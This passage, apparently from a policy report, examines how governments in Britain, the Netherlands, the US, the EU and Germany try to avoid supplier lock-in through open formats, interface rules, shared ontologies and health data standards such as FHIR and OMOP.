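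| Interface | How one system requests data from another | A new product can fetch claims automatically | How to link the claims |
| Meaning | What the records refer to | Every product treats a hostel room as a separate home | Thresholds, sort orders and screens |

Suppose the unit changes supplier and gets its records back in an open format. The new program can read the file, which has a column headed "link type" with values from 1 to 9. If only the old supplier's engineers know that 4 means "same address, ignoring room numbers", the new supplier has to ask them or guess. An open interface would transfer the data more quickly but would not explain the codes. The New York police wanted a translation key from Palantir for much the same reason.

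Engineers can agree on a file format among themselves, but officials have to agree on what the data means in their own work, for instance whether a household is everyone living at one address or everyone on one tenancy. Agreeing on definitions takes longer, and a supplier with a ready-made one can save officials the argument.

### Britain's open document rule

In 2014 the British government adopted the Open Document Format (ODF) for text files, spreadsheets and presentations that people need to edit. Its Open Standards team reviewed progress in *Open Document Format in government* (2018). Over two years, departments had cut the number of closed-format files they added to GOV.UK from about 8,000 a month to under 2,000. The number of open-format files they added also fell, from 4,000 a month to around 3,000.

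The open-format share rose from a third to about 60% because officials were publishing more of their text as ordinary web pages, not because they had adopted ODF. Web pages are arguably better. The team had hoped to end the government's reliance on closed formats and admitted that this "hasn't happened yet".

An independent count in March 2018 produced a lower figure. Tony Locke's RoboDoc, a program that searches government websites for editable documents, covered 80,000 pages and found that 21% of the documents were in an open format. The share was 28% for documents published in 2017 and 12% for those published in the first weeks of 2018. The two counts covered different sets of files, and the official one may have included plain data tables, which are open but aren't ODF. Neither count strongly supports calling ODF the normal format.

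The ODF rule still applies, and officials last updated the guidance, *Sharing or collaborating with government documents*, in January 2026. But a department could follow the rule fully and remain just as dependent on Microsoft, because Word can save files as ODF. The rule helps members of the public who don't own Word, but it was never likely to change which software civil servants use.

### The Dutch list: comply or explain

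The Netherlands has a much broader rule. Since 2008, central government bodies have had to ask for the relevant open standards whenever they buy software, and the duty now covers local government too. Forum Standaardisatie, a public advisory body, keeps the list of mandatory standards, which contained 42 in 2025. A buyer that leaves out a relevant standard must explain why in its annual report.

Bosma, de Groot and Gunsing (2026), in *Open standaarden bij aanbestedingen 2025*, checked 70 tenders against the list of open standards. Experts counted 1,080 cases in which buyers should have asked for a standard, and the buyers did so in 534 (49%). The share has stayed near half for years, and was 51% the year before, according to Forum Standaardisatie's *Monitor Open Standaarden 2025*.

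Only four of the 70 tenders asked for everything relevant. The researchers still rated 15 as "perfect", because they had introduced a bonus for tenders that mentioned the list or the policy in general terms. The buyers behind the other 66 owed an explanation, and ministries' annual reports rarely contained one. The education ministry reported no departures from the rule in 2025, although the sample included its purchasing and none of the four complete tenders was its own. (It may have disagreed with the experts about which standards were relevant, as several buyers did.)

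Buyers ask for some standards far more often than others. They nearly always ask for two international security standards, which the government's security rules already require. They asked for ODF in less than a quarter of relevant cases between 2021 and 2025. For standards on exchanging data between systems, the rate fell to 39% in 2025, compared with a five-year average of 50%.

At the request of a government data-sharing programme, the researchers also looked for several standards for defining what data means, including SKOS, a standard way to publish a shared vocabulary. The experts considered such a standard relevant in only two of the 70 tenders, and neither buyer had asked for it. A Dutch agency could follow every standard on the list and still leave its supplier to decide what most of its records mean.

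All these figures measure what buyers requested, not what suppliers delivered. Forum Standaardisatie thinks progress may be slow mainly because buyers and suppliers don't know which standards apply. Ignoring the list also seems to carry little penalty. E. van Marum, a state secretary at the interior ministry, told parliament in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* that the government was looking into checking tenders before they go out. Such checks would be more useful than the present reviews, which often reach buyers after they have signed the contract.

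### Modular weapons in the United States

American law requires major weapon programmes that have entered development since January 2019 to use a "modular open systems approach" as far as practicable. Congress later extended the requirement to other programmes. Under this approach, engineers build a weapon from separate parts and connect the most important ones through published or government-owned interfaces. The military can then, for example, buy a new sensor for an aircraft from another company without redesigning the aircraft.

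GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that 14 of 20 recent programmes reported using the approach to some extent, including all six of the Army's. GAO's annual review in June 2025 again found that most programmes reported using it. But some used it for most of a system and others for only a few connections, so the count overstates how open the weapons are.

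None of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs of a modular design with its benefits. Managers who rejected modular designs mostly worried about spending more at the start, but operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. If a system costs $300m to buy and $700m to run, a modular design that adds $30m to the purchase price would pay for itself by cutting running costs by a little over 4%.

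Two versions of the same missile show how much the choice of an open design depends on the people in charge. The Navy decided a modular design wasn't feasible for its version, and its officials could not remember whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force is adapting the missile for its own aircraft. Its leaders rejected a plan to keep the closed design, and the programme got the money to change it. Air Force officials told the auditors that companies had since started offering the Navy weapons built to the Air Force's interface standard, so a determined customer can change what companies sell.

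The law does much less to standardize what data mean. Suppose 80 of a brigade's 100 vehicles run, and 50 of those 80 have trained crews. One command system counts the vehicles that run and reports the brigade as 80% ready. Another counts only those that also have trained crews and reports 50%. Even if the two systems exchanged these figures through a flawless open interface, a general would still not know whether to send the brigade.

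Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, makes this argument about military command platforms. He writes that suppliers' engineers often choose the categories, that few senior leaders have seen them, and that AI coding tools can now rename or merge them while tidying up a program. Kamien discloses that his company sells to national security customers, and his examples of misleading categories are hypothetical. But his point about the law is sound, because the law covers interfaces and the rights to use them, not the definition of a term like "ready".

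### European law on switching suppliers

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, places duties on suppliers instead of buyers. A cloud provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and it normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, most providers cannot charge any fee for switching.

That is a real gain for customers whose main obstacle is an exit fee. The health authority in the lock-in example had a different problem. Its switching cost came from work such as rewriting applications and retraining staff, so a ban on exit fees would have saved it nothing. (The Act doesn't protect British customers in any case.)

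The Act's strongest duty, helping a customer get equivalent results from the new service, covers only basic infrastructure such as storage and computing power. A company that sells finished software must offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a common format, but it doesn't have to ensure that an ontology will work on a rival's platform.

The New York police would have had a better case under this law. A supplier may withhold data about how its service works internally to protect trade secrets, but not if that would impede or delay the customer's move. The Act is weaker for custom-built services, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for many such services under older contracts.

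Since January 2025, the EU's Interoperable Europe Act has required public bodies to assess how new binding requirements would affect digital services that cross borders, and to publish the results. It doesn't require them to choose the most open option, and it would mostly not apply to a purely domestic fraud system. The European Health Data Space regulation goes further towards giving data a shared meaning across systems. From March 2029, health record systems sold in the EU will have to exchange patient summaries and prescriptions in a common European format.

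### Public definitions and who uses them

The US justice and homeland security departments launched the National Information Exchange Model (NIEM) in 2005, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had exposed how badly agencies shared information. NIEM gives agencies common terms for things such as people, vehicles and arrests, which they use to build the messages they send each other. An article in FedScoop describes a trial in which the homeland security and defence departments added standard map data to these messages without tying themselves to one supplier's product.

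NIEM has lasted because agencies at every level of government can use it without replacing their own databases. This is also its main limit, because a police force can translate an arrest into NIEM's terms when it sends the record to another state and still use its supplier's categories for everything its own officers see.

In February 2024 the chief data officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies agreed on two baseline standards for ontologies, the Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontology. Gambini (2024) reported the decision in *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists* for the University at Buffalo, where the philosopher Barry Smith leads work on the Basic Formal Ontology. That ontology contains only very general categories, such as objects, events and roles, and the Common Core Ontology adds more specific terms to it.

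Such abstract categories can have practical effects. In the Basic Formal Ontology, "claimant" would be a role that a person has, not a kind of person. If a landlord also claimed benefits, a fraud unit that followed the standard would hold one record of a person with two roles, whereas a careless design might create two unlinked records. But neither standard would prompt the unit to record which addresses were hostels.

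Smith illustrates the cost of conflicting definitions with the Airbus A380. He says engineers' design programs represented holes in the fuselage differently, so the wiring came out slightly too short, a mistake he says cost $6bn. The usual explanation is that Airbus's factories used incompatible versions of their design software. A shared ontology might have helped, but so might using the same version of the software.

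It is unclear how far suppliers have adopted the 2024 standards. CUBRC, the research company that created the Common Core Ontology, uses them in its defence and police work. Palantir offers developers its own Defense Ontology, in which tanks, Humvees and aircraft can all share the properties of a "major end item". The military uses that term, so a supplier's model can follow official vocabulary quite closely. A supplier could also map its categories to the public ones, but somebody in government would have to check the mapping whenever either set changed.

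Congress evidently thought the agreement needed more support. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up a working group to govern ontologies across the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In March 2026 Kamien wrote that the command platforms that most needed agreed definitions were not yet part of this work. He also describes an earlier trial that converted official military definitions into machine-readable form. The definitions had deliberately left room for judgement, but the software needed exact ones, which the supplier's engineers will write if the government doesn't.

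The Pentagon has also tried to mix suppliers on one system. In May 2024 its AI office announced Open DAGIR, under which the government keeps ownership of its data and companies keep the rights to the applications they add. Palantir received $33m to bring other companies' products into a data environment that the government owned and Palantir ran. The AI office later gave Anduril, a weapons and software company, an agreement worth up to $100m to move data between units in the field. But a small firm that wants its application to work in an environment run by Palantir has a strong incentive to use Palantir's categories, even though the government owns the data.

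### Standards for health records

Health care has the most widely used public standards. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) defines common records, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result, and how one system requests them from another. American regulators required health record software to support FHIR to be certified, so the big suppliers had to build it in by the end of 2022. This requirement worked better than the Dutch list, probably because a supplier without certification would lose customers.

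FHIR's designers put what most systems need into the core standard and let users add the rest. That made the standard easier to adopt but left many definitions open. For example, the core has a field for when a patient's hospital stay ended, but hospitals still have to agree on when someone counts as ready to leave.

OMOP, a data model for medical research, requires each hospital to convert its own codes into a standard vocabulary. Researchers can then run the same study in many places without collecting the patients' records centrally. The European Medicines Agency uses it to study how medicines perform in ordinary care. Conversion can lose detail that the standard vocabulary doesn't contain. Hospitals also usually convert only a copy of their records, so staff such as operating theatre managers still work with the data model provided by the live system's supplier.

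The NHS's canonical data model is meant to reach that screen. Shadbolt advised the Health and Social Care Committee to make sure the model contains no supplier's intellectual property and to get a warranty from the supplier confirming this. A warranty would protect the NHS from a legal claim. The NHS could test whether the model is usable elsewhere by paying a second company to build one small product, such as the hypothetical hospital's discharge list, from the published definitions alone. Anything the company had to ask Palantir would be a gap in those definitions.

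### Greater Manchester's separate parts

Computer Weekly reported that the NHS board for Greater Manchester found none of the Federated Data Platform's region-wide products matched its own data system, whose parts it can replace one at a time. The board was judging its own system, but it had little reason to refuse a better one that came with national support.

The system isn't a direct substitute for the whole platform. Hennessy, who runs the region's data work, told the committee that it serves people who plan care across Greater Manchester, while a hospital that schedules operations needs different tools. The region had also worked together for much longer than many other NHS areas. It had spent a lot of time winning the public's consent to connect GP records, which no technical standard could have supplied, and it leaves out patients who object.

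Hennessy named Leeds, Dorset, Kent, London and the Thames Valley as other places with substantial systems of their own. Several areas bought theirs from Graphnet, and a joint programme let Graphnet's customers share dashboards. Sharing spread the cost but also gave each area another reason to stay with Graphnet. Hennessy gave MPs no cost for Manchester's system and said the full local cost of adopting the national platform was not well established, so it is hard to say which is cheaper.

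### Germany's two replacements

Germany chose ChapsVision, a French company, over Palantir for a domestic intelligence contract. Computer Weekly cites the decision as evidence that Europeans can assemble an equivalent platform. The decision is good evidence that an experienced buyer thought so, but it does not establish that the software works as well, and an intelligence service is unlikely to publish performance results.

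France's domestic intelligence service renewed its contract with Palantir for three years in December 2025, although it had been looking for a French alternative since at least 2022. By the renewal, it had used the American software for almost a decade and may have had a lot to rebuild if it switched.

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein has published more about its costs. In 2024 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with LibreOffice, whose open-source code anyone may inspect, change and share. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source email. In December 2025 its digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, said that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice. He expected the state to save over €15m in licence fees in 2026, compared with €9m of one-off spending that year.

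Those figures put the state about €6m ahead in the first year, but they exclude staff time. Some employees, including judges, complained of faults and delays during the email move. Assuming an hour of work costs €40, the first year's gain would disappear if 30,000 employees lost five hours each, which could easily happen. The licence savings recur each year, though, while most of the disruption should not.

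The remaining fifth of workplaces still needed Word or Excel because specialist government programs depended on them. For example, a caseworker's program might open Word to produce a letter. The open file format did not help because the dependence was in the connection between the two programs. Replacing an office suite also does not change the specialist programs' own categories, so we can learn little from the move about how hard it would be to replace an ontology.

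### The case for buying one product

Hennessy called the NHS platform a "jack of all trades, master of none", but he also said it helped some of its users and gave newly formed regional boards a quick way to start. A body that combines six products has to keep them working together after every update and work out which supplier to call when something fails, whereas a body with an integrated product has only one to call. An integrated product may also be more secure, because security rules like Foundry's follow the data automatically from one step to the next.

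Suppose this work takes three engineers, whatever the size of the organisation. A region with 30 engineers can spare three, but a hospital with two cannot. At £70,000 each, the three would cost £210,000 a year, which might exceed the saving from cheaper components. If seven hospitals shared the team, each would pay £30,000. Small bodies can have separable systems if they pool their staff, but they would first have to agree on common definitions, and each would give up some control over how it defines its own data.

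Hennessy wanted the national NHS team to concentrate on standards and let local organisations develop their own solutions. That would suit Manchester well. A hospital still working from spreadsheets would probably need a finished product as well as standards, and accepting that product would be safer if the NHS controlled the definitions inside it.

### Domestic and open products have makers too

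In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, Onwurah (2026) urges ministers to use public purchasing to support British companies or in-house teams. Her argument is strongest on national security, since a foreign government has less power over a domestic supplier. An American company may have to hand over data to the US authorities even if it stores that data abroad. Switching to a British supplier would reduce that risk but leave most of the design questions unanswered.

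DataWalk, a Polish company, markets its software to governments as an alternative to Palantir, but like Palantir it builds its software around an ontology and links between records. If the fraud unit bought DataWalk and linked claimants by address, it would flag the same 100 hostel residents. A British supplier could set the theatre list to favour full operating theatres for the same commercial reason as an American one.

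Outsiders can see such choices in open-source code only if they know where to look and can read the code. A hospital may also lack the staff to change them, and so depend on whichever company maintains the program. State-owned definitions also reflect the choices of the people who wrote them. The Los Angeles police devised their own scoring scheme, and the Dutch police built their own crime forecasts without checking them for bias.

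Public ownership of a data model gives people outside the supplier a way to change it. If the benefits department published its definition of an address, a hostel charity could point out that it left out room numbers and ask for a correction. The department might refuse, but it couldn't say the definition belonged to someone else.
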